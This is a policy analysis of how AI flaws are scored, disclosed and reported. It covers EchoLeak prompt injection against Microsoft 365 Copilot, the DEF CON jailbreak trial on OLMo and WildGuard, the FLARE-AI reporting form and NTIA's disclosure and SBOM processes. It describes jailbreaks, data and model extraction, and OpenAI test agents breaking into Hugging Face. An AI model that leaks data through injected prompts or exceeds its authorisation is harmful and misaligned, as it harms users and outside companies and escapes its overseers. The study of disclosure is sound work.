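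Comparing the two scales on EchoLeak requires a CVSS 4.0 score. If the attack is treated as a serious leak from Copilot alone, that score is 8.7 if the employee's question doesn't count as interaction and 7.1 if it counts as passive interaction. A scorer who sees Copilot as a limited, read-only assistant might give OWASP's ten AI features a total of 2.5, while one who stresses its broad access and unpredictability might give them 6.5. With a working demonstration and no credit for protections, those totals raise the 8.7 to 9.0 or 9.5, and the 7.1 to 7.8 or 8.9. These scores are illustrative, not official, but they show that the CVSS question about interaction can decide whether EchoLeak is critical or high, however the scorer rates the AI features.

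OWASP's own lowest-scoring example is also a prompt injection. An attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results.

| Scale | EchoLeak | OWASP's example of a shifted goal |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NIST (version 3.1) | 2.1, low (version 4.0) |
| OWASP's AIVSS | 7.8 to 9.5, high or critical (illustrative) | 7.1, high |
| Microsoft's classes | Critical, or important if the employee's question counts as interaction | Content issue, with no security rating |

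The two scales give similar ratings to EchoLeak, in which an outsider steals data. They give completely different ratings to the assistant that gives wrong answers, because OWASP scores the agent's potential to do damage, while Microsoft looks for a specific harm to another user. A third scale, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, rates prompt injection anywhere from low to high.

Even one company's severity ratings can conflict. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists another Copilot leak, CVE-2025-53787, that Microsoft rated critical, although its CVSS score of 7.5 was only in the high range. A customer would therefore rank this leak level with EchoLeak by Microsoft's rating but well below it by CVSS score.

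There is little direct evidence on whether different people would score the same AI flaw alike. Microsoft and NIST differed on two of eight answers for EchoLeak. According to a change history of the record, CISA, which uses a separate decision scheme, first rated the attack's technical impact as "partial" and changed this to "total" within three days. One flaw is too few to generalise from, and OWASP does not appear to have tested whether independent scorers reach the same AIVSS result. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Several teams could score the same twenty AI flaws, half of them with a guide and half without, using reports that state how many attack attempts succeeded. This would also provide the comparison missing from the medical pilots.

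## Separate reporting systems for AI flaws

The medical-device guide helped people apply an existing standard to a new field. Some AI researchers have instead proposed new systems that would run alongside CVE and accept reports of flaws that CVE excludes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) sets out an especially thorough plan, and hackers tested much of it at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024. In July 2026, several people involved in that trial released FLARE-AI, an online form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system.

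### Flaws judged against the developer's own claims

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope. The intent is what the developer says the model is for, preferably with figures. They give the example of a malware detector that should wrongly flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand. The scope sets out the model's limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. Developers would publish both in an extended model card covering the whole system, including its filters.

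A flaw in this sense can exist without an attacker or a security breach. If a developer promised that its image generator was free of demographic bias, and nearly all its pictures of doctors showed men, that would be a flaw. It might not be one if the developer had made no such promise. The CVE Program applies one definition to every product, whereas here what counts as a flaw depends partly on each developer's claims.

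Cattell and colleagues also expect machine-learning models to make mistakes. Telling a supplier that its spam filter missed one email is of little use, but showing it an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. But some outputs are so bad that a developer would regard a single case as a flaw. The person reporting a flaw would submit inputs, outputs and an argument that they contradict the model card. The developer could reject the report because the behaviour was intended or out of scope, or because the evidence was statistically weak, for example if the reporter had picked out only the failures.

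A reporter whose submission is rejected could appeal to an independent panel, which Cattell and colleagues compare to the Roots that handle disputes in the CVE Program. The panel could look at the developer's confidential data without passing it to the reporter. Accepted flaws would go into a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. The system would also keep the reporter's examples and rerun them from time to time, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

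The weak point is that developers write the documents that others use to judge them, so a developer that promises very little has few flaws to report. For example, one of the paper's sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a "common use" clause, which brings a widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope even if its developer never planned for it, but they do not specify how widespread the use must be. They also acknowledge that model cards follow no standard, and found the one for Mistral's base model too sparse for this process.

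### The trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) is a case study of the trial by its organisers and judges. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI that ran with a separate safety filter called WildGuard. The organisers concentrated on the process of reporting flaws in one model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), whereas participants at the previous year's event had looked for single prompts that tricked various models.

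Participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges considered each problem's importance, the evidence for it and whether it contradicted the documentation. They sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason for rejection was that the reporter had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

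McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the judges accepted. The judges paid $500 for a systematic flaw and $50 for an interesting single prompt, and gave one participant a $1,000 bonus. If they paid only in these amounts, at most 12 of the 200 reports could have earned $500.

The judges introduced the $50 payment for single jailbreaks during the first day, because most participants were used to proving a vulnerability with one working example. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for single ones. These changes frustrated one security engineer, but he kept talking to the judges, learned to show more general failures and left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

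Other decisions were difficult for reasons that would also apply to a CNA. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the law and customs of the user's country. Judging some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry. While processing reports, the judges also discovered that the event's version of WildGuard sent harmful requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier than if WildGuard had blocked the requests outright. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models, and a CNA would have had to decide which product to name.

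If a flaw means behavior that contradicts a model's documentation, a developer can fix it by changing the documentation. For example, a policy researcher got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Because the model card implied support for all common uses, the judges accepted this as a flaw and changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the change makes harm much less likely among responsible users. But OLMo itself did not change, and someone who hadn't read the card would have got the same bad advice.

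The organisers deliberately made the card's claims too good to be true, which gave participants plenty to contradict. A commercial developer would probably claim less. The trial is also weak evidence about independent appeals, because the panel came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with the panel, but McGregor and colleagues do not describe any outside body that could overrule it.

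The record-keeping is a better reason for optimism, because the organisers' software logged every prompt and output, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. People who report flaws in commercial chatbots rarely have a complete log that both sides can trust.

### Two databases with their own numbers

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which has an entry for the copied Proofpoint filter, is closer to CVE in form. It publicly lists reported problems in many suppliers' systems and sorts them under security, ethics and performance, so it can include reports of bias as well as security flaws. However, Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had no process for coordinating disclosure and no way for a supplier to rebut an entry.

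*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes another database, with "AI-CVE" numbers and a separate list of weakness types called AI-CWE. The standard record has 15 fields. Many, such as description, severity and affected products, are familiar from CVE and the NVD, but others cover the model's details, the root cause and ways to reduce the risk. A separate inventory, called an AI bill of materials, would document the model and its data.

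Fazelnia and colleagues use a membership inference attack, which reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data, as their worked example. It leaves much for a new database to settle. A single entry covers services from both Google and Amazon. They score the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for exposing confidential information, although the training data listed are images of handwritten digits. They give no formula for the score. They want severity measures designed for AI, with regular rescoring as models change, and accept that a reliable method needs more research. Their sample weakness type, inadequate input filtering, also overlaps with the existing CWE entry on deliberately altered inputs, so a developer could end up looking for the same mistake under two numbers.

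Another group's proposals, summarised in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), put more emphasis on getting reports to the right people. They include a checklist for outside testers, legal and practical protections for those acting in good faith, bounties for flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass standard reports to everyone affected. The researcher Shayne Longpre complained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that people either emailed a flaw to the developer and heard nothing more, or publicised it on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later wanted an independent body to do much the same job for jailbreaks as the centre would do for AI flaws in general.

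### What FLARE-AI's developers found

FLARE-AI puts part of that plan into software. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 existing reporting systems, examined between July 2025 and January 2026. Eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, nine offered a route to public disclosure, and only three let people report anonymously. The forms varied greatly in length, as this selection shows.

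| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's disclosure form, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE's form for AI incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The short forms often leave out details that a developer needs. Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or in another company's product, but most reporting systems collect little more than the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask about plans for public disclosure, although report recipients told the researchers that this information was critical in deciding what to handle first.

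Longpre and colleagues underestimate what the CVE Program already does. They write that it has recorded only two flaws related to machine learning, a figure that also appears in the 2024 plan. EchoLeak and the GitLab prompt injections are further examples, and Maugeri's automated count suggests there are hundreds. The case for a common form doesn't depend on this figure, because there would still be no obvious place to report many jailbreaks and biased outputs. But the figure could lead readers to think that CVE and AI flaws hardly overlap, when a new system would have to handle a lot of overlap.

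### The form and its recipients

FLARE-AI's developers chose a very broad definition of "flaw", almost word for word the one in H.R. 9333. A flaw no longer has to contradict a model card. It can violate an implicit policy instead. The form accepts vulnerabilities, incidents and hazards, which are sorted afterwards.

A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Merely possessing or sending such material can be a crime, so if the answer to the third question is yes, the ordinary submission stops and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities.

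The first two answers sort everything else into four types. On the natural reading, a flaw that has caused harm is a "security incident" if a malicious person could use it and a "real-world incident" if not. A flaw that hasn't caused harm is a "vulnerability" or a "hazard" by the same test. Later questions depend on the type, so someone reporting a hazard doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

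Each report must include the AI system, a classification, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional, and a reporter who cannot identify the system can choose "unknown". Reporters can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence, the session in which it appeared, supporting files and any plans to publish. They can rate severity for individuals and for society separately. Academics had asked for separate ratings because a model that flatters its users may do little harm to each one but a lot across millions.

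At the end, the reporter can download the result as a machine-readable file and choose where to send it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the earlier answers: the developer if the reporter named a model, CERT/CC for a security flaw, and the incident databases for harm that has already occurred. It can also rearrange the answers for AVID, CERT/CC or a CVE ID request.

FLARE-AI therefore leaves out the parts of the 2024 plan that most resemble CVE. Nobody at FLARE-AI decides whether a flaw is genuine, hears appeals or publishes a numbered list. If a reporter sends a jailbreak to a CNA, the CNA still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability, though it may have better evidence.

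Much of the delivery system was also unfinished when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described FLARE-AI as a demonstration that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, with connections to others still in development. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* presents FLARE-AI and the university's CERT/CC as possible links in a federal reporting chain that could include an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.

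FLARE-AI has no measured results yet. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether people report more flaws with it and whether recipients sort the reports faster. The developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in mid-2025, and security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. These sessions revealed ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and a need to explain uploaded files, which the developers then addressed.

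### Reporting the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Someone reporting the incident on the form would have at least two problems to describe. One is whatever weakness let the agents in, and the other is that the agents attacked a company outside the test.

| | Weakness in the systems entered | The agents' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who could correct it | Hugging Face, or the supplier of a faulty product it used | OpenAI |
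| CVE ID | Possible, if a product had a vulnerability | None under current practice |
| Danger if only the other problem is corrected | Another attacker could use the same way in | The agents could find another way in, or another target |

The first column covers ordinary security work. If the agents exploited a bug in a piece of software, the software's CNA could assign the bug a CVE ID without considering who or what had exploited it. If they got in through a mistake specific to Hugging Face's set-up, there might be nothing to assign an ID to. The controls that should have confined the agents might also contain a bug that qualifies for an ID. But other developers wouldn't learn from any of these records that agents under test had gone beyond their authority, which they could learn from a FLARE-AI report.

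For the agents' conduct, the answer to the first question is yes, since the break-in had already happened and harmed another company. The second question is harder because no outsider directed the agents, but someone with bad intent might be able to provoke the same behaviour on purpose. A reporter who considers that possibility would answer yes and file a security incident, while one who considers only what happened might answer no and file a real-world incident, which has different follow-up questions.

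The next step is to name the AI system. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the break-in, according to the letter from Beyer and his colleagues, so Hugging Face may not have known at first whose agents were responsible. If so, it would have had to choose "unknown". FLARE-AI matches reports to developers by the system named, so it would have had no basis for suggesting OpenAI, the company that most needed the report. Hugging Face could still have sent the report to CERT/CC, whose staff might have asked developers about it.

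After the reporter selected OpenAI, FLARE-AI would show the company's published policies to help identify which one the agents had violated. Those policies are mostly rules for customers, but OpenAI was running this test itself, so the reporter would do better to rely on an implicit policy that agents under test should not break into other companies. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its servers, but only OpenAI could supply the agents' instructions or repeat the test. A complete report would need information from both companies, and FLARE-AI cannot make either contribute.

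### Duplicates, junk and silence

One report could easily produce several records. A prompt injection that leaked someone's data might get a CVE ID, an AVID number and an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms that have already occurred. Longpre and colleagues reply that they want to connect the existing systems without competing with them. Their sample report carries a unique identifier that every recipient could quote, although none is obliged to.

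FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves each recipient to spot duplicates alone. Security researchers warned during the consultation that slight variations on one prompt could flood the system. The lack of a central store also makes FLARE-AI less useful for reviewing the standards, because reviewers couldn't simply count how many reported flaws had failed to get a CVE ID.

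Too few people may use FLARE-AI, but if it became popular, it could overwhelm recipients with poor reports. Apple now limits how many bug reports a researcher can submit, after poor AI-written reports clogged its review process. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the limit stopped an Italian start-up from reporting a serious flaw. A form that sends one report to a dozen organisations could multiply that burden. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system, like Bugcrowd's, so that recipients can filter out people with a record of bad reports. Such a system would be hard to combine with anonymous reporting, which FLARE-AI allows to protect people who fear retaliation.

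The form also leaves the line between a flaw and an incident unclear. Longpre and colleagues define both a hazard and a vulnerability as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them mainly by which profession uses the word. Their sample report describes someone extracting part of OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface. It reads like a researcher's demonstration, but the file marks it as having caused real-world harm. It also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, although the complete extraction it describes was from two other models. If their own example is this hard to classify, the public will probably make many more mistakes. They argue that accepting a badly labelled report is better than turning away a reporter who doesn't know the right term.

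A developer can also ignore a FLARE-AI report. Longpre and colleagues call the system a tool for coordination and say it is not designed for reporting to regulators. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news report, relays specialists' warnings that the system will need the backing of organisations with enough authority to validate cases. Cattell and colleagues thought developers would respond largely out of self-interest, since they should want to hear about a flaw before someone exploits it. They also point to researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later. Such a deadline puts pressure on a developer only if the finder is free to publish and can do so safely, so it would be of little help to someone who is bound by a bounty programme's non-disclosure agreement or who has found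 a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions.

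## Two earlier government-convened processes, on vulnerability disclosure and on software bills of materials

FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to answer reports, since nobody can order them to. The US Commerce Department has twice tried to get voluntary cooperation on related problems by bringing the interested parties together. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened one process in 2015–16 on vulnerability disclosure and another in 2018–21 on software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. The Secure AI Act would have had NIST, another Commerce agency, hold similar meetings on AI flaws, and H.R. 9333 would require NIST to try to hold them.

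### Why NTIA began with disclosure

In March 2015 NTIA and a Commerce Department task force asked the public which cybersecurity problems a consensus process could help with, and suggested a dozen topics. They received 35 comments from companies, trade associations, civil society groups and independent experts. NTIA chose to address how security researchers and suppliers should work together. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Promote Collaboration on Vulnerability Research Disclosure* (2015), the notice of the first meeting, describes an argument that began before 2000. Researchers complained that suppliers responded slowly and left users at risk. Suppliers worried about the cost of dealing with every report, and about flaws becoming public before a fix was ready.

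An international standard on disclosure already existed, so the main problem was getting people to use such guidance. Angela Simpson, NTIA's deputy head, told the first meeting that the aim was not necessarily to develop new standards or "arbitrate between existing ones". Simpson (2015) said in *Remarks of Deputy Assistant Secretary Angela Simpson at the Vulnerability Research Disclosure* that NTIA would be a neutral convener and would not make rules or enforce anything. Participants would decide what to produce, and NTIA would judge success by how far organisations put the results into practice.

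The meeting took place in Berkeley, California, on 29 September 2015. Anyone could attend, or watch online and take part by phone. In *The Loya Jirga of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Dave Aitel (2015), of the security company Immunity, listed Oracle, Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Juniper and SAP among those the department had wanted to take part, and complained that a day of talk had produced only an agreement to meet again. He also doubted that people would see the department as neutral, because he felt it had recently ambushed them over the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.

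NTIA's rough notes of the discussion record some of the same concerns. Participants raised the imbalance of power between a large supplier and a lone researcher, researchers' fear of prosecution, and how to include the views of smaller companies. Someone objected that the discussion was mixing installed software with software hosted by the supplier. The CVE Program did not change its rules to cover serious flaws in hosted services until 2024.

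### What researchers and suppliers told the survey

By December 2015 the participants had formed four working groups, on awareness and adoption, safety, flaws that affect several suppliers, and economic incentives. Some people suggested merging the multi-supplier group into another effort, but NTIA's notes record the objection that both groups were already "struggling for engagement". All the groups except the one on economic incentives presented results at the last of the four meetings, in November 2016.

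The awareness group surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 companies that supplied or operated technology. Its report, NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, found that 92% of the researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a supplier. Only 15% expected payment, while 70% expected regular communication about the flaw. Nearly all (95%) expected the supplier to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, but this had happened for only 58%. More than a quarter had published a flaw because a supplier missed a deadline. Barton-Cooper had much the same complaint about the jailbreak he reported to SpaceXAI.

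The group used the companies' answers to sort them into "more mature" and "less mature". Most of the more mature companies used each practice in the survey except bug bounties, which fewer than one in five offered. Only about two in five of the more mature companies had looked at the ISO standards on disclosure and handling, while 76% had examined their own practices. Among the less mature, fewer than 20% had done either. A review of the standards for AI flaws would therefore need to consider that companies may not have read an international standard even when a suitable one exists.

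The 92% figure is probably too high for researchers in general. The group promoted the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected it to attract people who already knew about disclosure. Washington Technology's *Government wants better cyber info-sharing with industry* (2016) reported that Jen Ellis of the security company Rapid7, who presented the results, acknowledged that the survey was an imperfect measurement. Some questions also produced odd results. Researchers could choose more than one answer about their communication with suppliers, and about 55% called it mostly frustrating while about 61% called it mostly productive.

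Open-source developers complained that the group had assumed a commercial supplier when writing its survey questions. The group apologised and said that in future it would write them a separate survey, or at least ask for their help with the questions. People reviewing AI flaws could easily make the same mistake, since volunteers maintain much of the software used to build and run AI, and the developer of an open model may have no staff to handle reports.

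### A template and a set of guidelines

The safety group wrote a model policy for companies new to vulnerability disclosure, especially makers of cars and medical devices. NTIA's *“Early Stage” Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Template* (2016) shows a company how to state which products it will accept reports on, how to submit them, and what a finder can do without facing legal action. It recommends starting with a small programme and expanding it. It also warns that any fixed deadline could be both too long and too short for a safety-critical system, because a delay and a hasty repair can each endanger people.

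According to the template, car and device makers had already used it before its release. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, commented on the template and repeated its advice that companies should work with security researchers. The group planned a revised version for early 2017, but CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* still refers readers to version 1.1, from December 2016.

The multi-supplier group worked with FIRST, the association that publishes CVSS. FIRST and ICASI, an industry consortium, had set up a group on coordinating vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Addressing the challenges of vulnerability coordination*. That group's guidelines cover harder cases than the ISO standards do, such as a flaw in an open-source library that many products share, or a leak before all suppliers are ready. AI developers face similar problems with jailbreaks that transfer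 between models and with inherited backdoors.

FIRST kept working on these guidelines after NTIA's meetings ended. In 2020 it released a new version, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, which cites the NTIA process. The guidelines most likely fared better than the template because FIRST is a permanent organisation whose members need them, whereas the safety group existed only for the process.

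### The second process and its hospital trial

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company with good SBOMs can search them to see which of its products are affected. In July 2018, NTIA began a process to agree on what an SBOM should contain and how suppliers should share it.

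NTIA's page for the process, *Software Component Transparency*, lists 13 full meetings up to April 2021. The speakers at the first meeting came from Oracle, Siemens Healthineers, Veracode, the software company PTC, the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system and CERT/CC. Participants then formed four groups. One defined the problem and later specified what an SBOM should contain, one studied how people would use SBOMs, one compared existing formats, and one ran a trial in healthcare.

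The trial tested whether hospitals could use software bills of materials (SBOMs) that device makers produced. NewYork-Presbyterian and Siemens led it, and NTIA's *Healthcare Proof of Concept* (2018) also names Cedars-Sinai, Abbott, Bayer and Philips as participants. In April 2019 the manufacturers began producing SBOMs in two formats, SPDX and SWID. The hospitals started using them in May to assess purchases and manage devices they already owned. Participants recorded their experience on forms so the group could compare results.

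The hospitals identified vulnerable components and software that suppliers no longer supported. But notes of the June meeting record several practical problems (NTIA, 2019). Hospital staff had to match many components to known vulnerabilities by hand, because names differed between the SBOMs and the databases. They did not fully trust the manufacturers' lists to be complete. Some manufacturers had compiled their lists by hand, partly because the information was in PDFs that software could not easily read.

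According to NTIA's notes from April 2019, participants had agreed to use the trial to "look for surprises", not to set the minimum contents of an SBOM. This was sensible, because six or so large organisations in one industry could not decide what every software supplier should provide. Still, the trial gave the other groups evidence that discussion alone could not have produced. NIST could run a similar trial for AI, in which several CNAs process the same reports of prompt injections, jailbreaks and poisoned models and record where they had difficulty.

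### How participants dealt with disagreements

NTIA told participants that no single organisation or government should decide what an SBOM was. Participants could not settle disagreements by a vote or ruling, so they needed other ways to make progress.

Participants sometimes kept more than one option. The formats group did not choose between SPDX and SWID because each suited a different stage in a program's life. Users of a third format, CycloneDX, then asked why it was missing. By April 2021 NTIA was planning a "plugfest" to test whether all three could carry the same basic information, according to Inside Cybersecurity. The compromise kept everyone involved, but software suppliers and their customers had to deal with three formats.

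Participants also postponed difficult subjects. They left hosted software out of the first phase and did not settle what to do when a component has a vulnerability that does not affect the product containing it. They later returned to the vulnerability question, and by October 2020 they had a draft on how suppliers could tell customers whether a product was affected. Progress on hosted software was much slower. The current US guidance, from 2026, covers hosted software but leaves any extra information such software needs to other documents.

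Naming products proved especially hard. One participant called CPE, the format the NVD uses to identify products, an example of "what not to do", partly because a product gets a CPE name only when someone finds a vulnerability in it. Others wanted to keep CPE because their systems already relied on it. Participants discussed lists of aliases as a temporary solution. The two vendor names recorded for the PyTorch flaw show that the problem remains.

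These methods would be less useful for the review in section 4(c) of the Secure AI Act, which called for a judgment on existing standards. Neither NTIA process had to make such a judgment, and participants could not make one by keeping several options or postponing a subject. They could perhaps agree on a list of cases the standards handle badly and leave NIST's director to decide whether those cases amount to a failure.

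### From voluntary documents to a federal order

The groups had published their first documents by November 2019. They then worked on tools, wider adoption and a second healthcare trial, which also involved security companies. In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity directed NTIA to publish "minimum elements" for an SBOM.

On 2 June, NTIA asked for public comments in *Software Bill of Materials Elements and Considerations* (2021), which draws on the documents and practical evidence that participants had produced since 2018. NTIA published the minimum elements on 12 July. They include seven kinds of information, such as a component's name, version and supplier, along with expectations for automation and for how organisations should produce and share SBOMs. NTIA, rather than the participants, now made the decision because the order had given the agency the task.

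The treatment of hashes shows how the content changed as it moved from the working group to the agency. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that lets a customer check exactly which version they have. It was one of five basic elements in the group's June 2019 draft, although participants were still arguing about which elements to require and accepted that suppliers could not always provide one. The seven fields of 2021, which FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* lists, did not include a hash, but the 2026 elements do.

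CISA, which now leads the government's work on SBOMs, put a revised draft out for comment in August 2025 and received more than 90 responses, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*. CISA published the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, most of them foreign. It replaces NTIA's document and adds ten elements, including the hash, the component's licence and a digital signature. It also covers AI software, though CISA accepts that AI may need extra information. The G7 countries had published separate guidance on that information in May. CISA thus kept one baseline for all software and left the special features of AI to a supplement, an approach that could also suit CVE records.

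### How widely people use SBOMs

Governments now ask for SBOMs in several settings. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include one in their technical documentation. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies seeking work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, to prepare detailed bills of materials covering their whole supply chain. FOSSA, which sells SBOM tools, considers the 2021 elements enormously influential and cites their use in White House memos on software purchasing and FDA guidance on medical devices.

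It is much less clear how many organisations use the lists they receive, since a supplier can satisfy a contract by sending a file that nobody opens. CISA reports growing adoption and better tools, but its evidence is mostly examples of other governments' guidance and laws. NTIA (2022) reported that companies with SBOMs quickly found the flaw in Log4j, a very widely used logging component, in their own software. Supporters had promised this benefit, but NTIA was summing up its own project and gave no figures.

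### The two processes compared

| | Vulnerability disclosure | Software bills of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How researchers and suppliers should work together | What a list of components should contain, and how to share it |
| Duration | September 2015 to December 2016 | July 2018 to 2021 |
| Decision rule | Consensus, with NTIA as neutral convener | Consensus until 2021, when NTIA decided the minimum elements after public comment |
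| Trial use | None organised, though some companies used the template early | Hospitals and device makers exchanged real lists, in two phases |
| Output | A survey report, a template policy and multi-supplier guidelines | Definitions, use cases, a survey of formats, trial reports and later the minimum elements |
| Main reasons for adoption | Customers' expectations, corporate responsibility and lower costs | Customers' needs in healthcare, then government purchasing and regulation |

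Both processes took more than a year to produce their first public documents, nearly 15 months for disclosure and up to 16 for SBOMs. NTIA held the first disclosure meeting 82 days after announcing the topic, and the first SBOM meeting 43 days after announcing that process. The Senate bill would have given NIST only 30 days to start, on a subject with less agreement about basic terms. H.R. 9333 allows three years for a larger set of tasks. The SBOM process took about three years to agree on one kind of list, and still left several problems for later.

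### Whether consensus needs a mandate

Some people doubt that voluntary agreements have much effect until a government makes them compulsory. The history of SBOMs offers some support for this view. NTIA recalled that the SBOM began as an "obscure idea", and governments imposed the requirements that companies now face. Participants in the disclosure process also looked for outside pressure. In December 2015 they discussed writing standard terms for purchasing contracts and asking insurers to require disclosure programmes, and the FDA told them that regulatory incentives could be valuable.

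But organisations acted before anyone required it. In the 2016 survey, about four in five mature companies said they had a disclosure policy because their customers cared about security. Two-thirds cited corporate responsibility, and 54% said such policies reduced other costs. Regulation was also an option, but it was not among the three main reasons the group reported. These companies had volunteered for a survey about disclosure, so their motives may not be typical. Hospitals and device makers tested SBOMs two years before the executive order, although the manufacturers knew that the FDA might use the results.

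Consensus can be enough for organisations that already have a reason to cooperate, and a mandate can reach the others. Disclosure policies have also moved from voluntary to mandatory for some organisations. CISA made them compulsory for federal civilian agencies in 2020, and the EU will require them of manufacturers from 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. It is hard to tell how much NTIA's meetings influenced either rule, and nobody can measure the mandates' effect without adoption figures from before and after.

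The SBOM mandate also depended on the earlier consensus. NTIA could hardly have defined the minimum elements in two months if participants had not spent three years working out the terms, comparing formats and learning from hospitals what went wrong. Inside Cybersecurity's *NTIA software transparency work to inform FDA, NIST initiatives* reported that some participants were already helping the FDA and NIST draft guidance while the process was still running.

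Changes to the CVE rules, CWE or CVSS would need fewer people to adopt them. If a review convinced the CVE Board, MITRE and FIRST, they could make the changes themselves, and thousands of companies would encounter the new rules in their ordinary work. Jailbreak reporting is closer to the situation NTIA faced, because each developer decides whether to accept reports and on what terms.

### Whether large companies dominated

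Large companies can take part more easily. At one stage the four SBOM groups scheduled three weekly calls and one every two weeks, each an hour long, so following all of them took about three and a half hours a week before any drafting. A company can assign an employee to do this, but an independent researcher has to give up paid work. None of the six speakers at the first SBOM meeting appeared as an independent researcher or on behalf of an open-source project.

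Suppliers' participation in the disclosure process does not show that they dominated it, and the results were not obviously those they would have chosen. The survey report emphasized researchers' fear of legal threats, and the template encouraged companies to promise not to sue people who followed the rules. The report's contributors included Microsoft and SAP, but also two independent researchers and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The promise was a small concession for the biggest software companies, though. Aitel recalled another participant's point that Microsoft and Google had taken fifteen years to learn that suing people for sharing information was a bad idea.

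In the SBOM process, participants complained that too few suppliers attended. The group studying current practice noted in June 2019 that medical suppliers in particular seemed unaware that SBOMs would be useful. Hospital staff were blunter in interviews, and one told the group "our vendors are clueless!", according to Inside Cybersecurity. A review of AI flaws could have the same difficulty if the developers that ignore jailbreak reports also decline to take part.

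The records suggest that a few experts had more influence than any one company. Art Manion of CERT/CC presented the multi-supplier guidelines in 2016, spoke at the first SBOM meeting in 2018 and was still explaining the guidelines when FIRST revised them. Josh Corman presented the safety template while at a think tank, and two years later spoke at the SBOM meeting as PTC's security chief. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, had contributed to the survey ten years earlier. These experts have experience that newcomers lack, but they also tend to know the same problems and colleagues.

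The criticism is hard to test further because NTIA's notes seldom record who made a comment or whose objection changed a draft. NIST could make a future review easier to check by publishing who attended each meeting, who paid for their attendance, and which objections the drafters rejected.

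## NIST's 2026 consultation on the National Vulnerability Database

In August 2026, NIST asked the public for written advice on modernising the NVD for an age of AI. Four months earlier, it had stopped trying to enrich every CVE record because records were arriving faster than its analysts could process them. The consultation is mainly about coping with that volume, some of which comes from AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software. It covers flaws in AI systems only indirectly. NIST does not appear to have held meetings like NTIA's on whether the reporting standards suit AI flaws.

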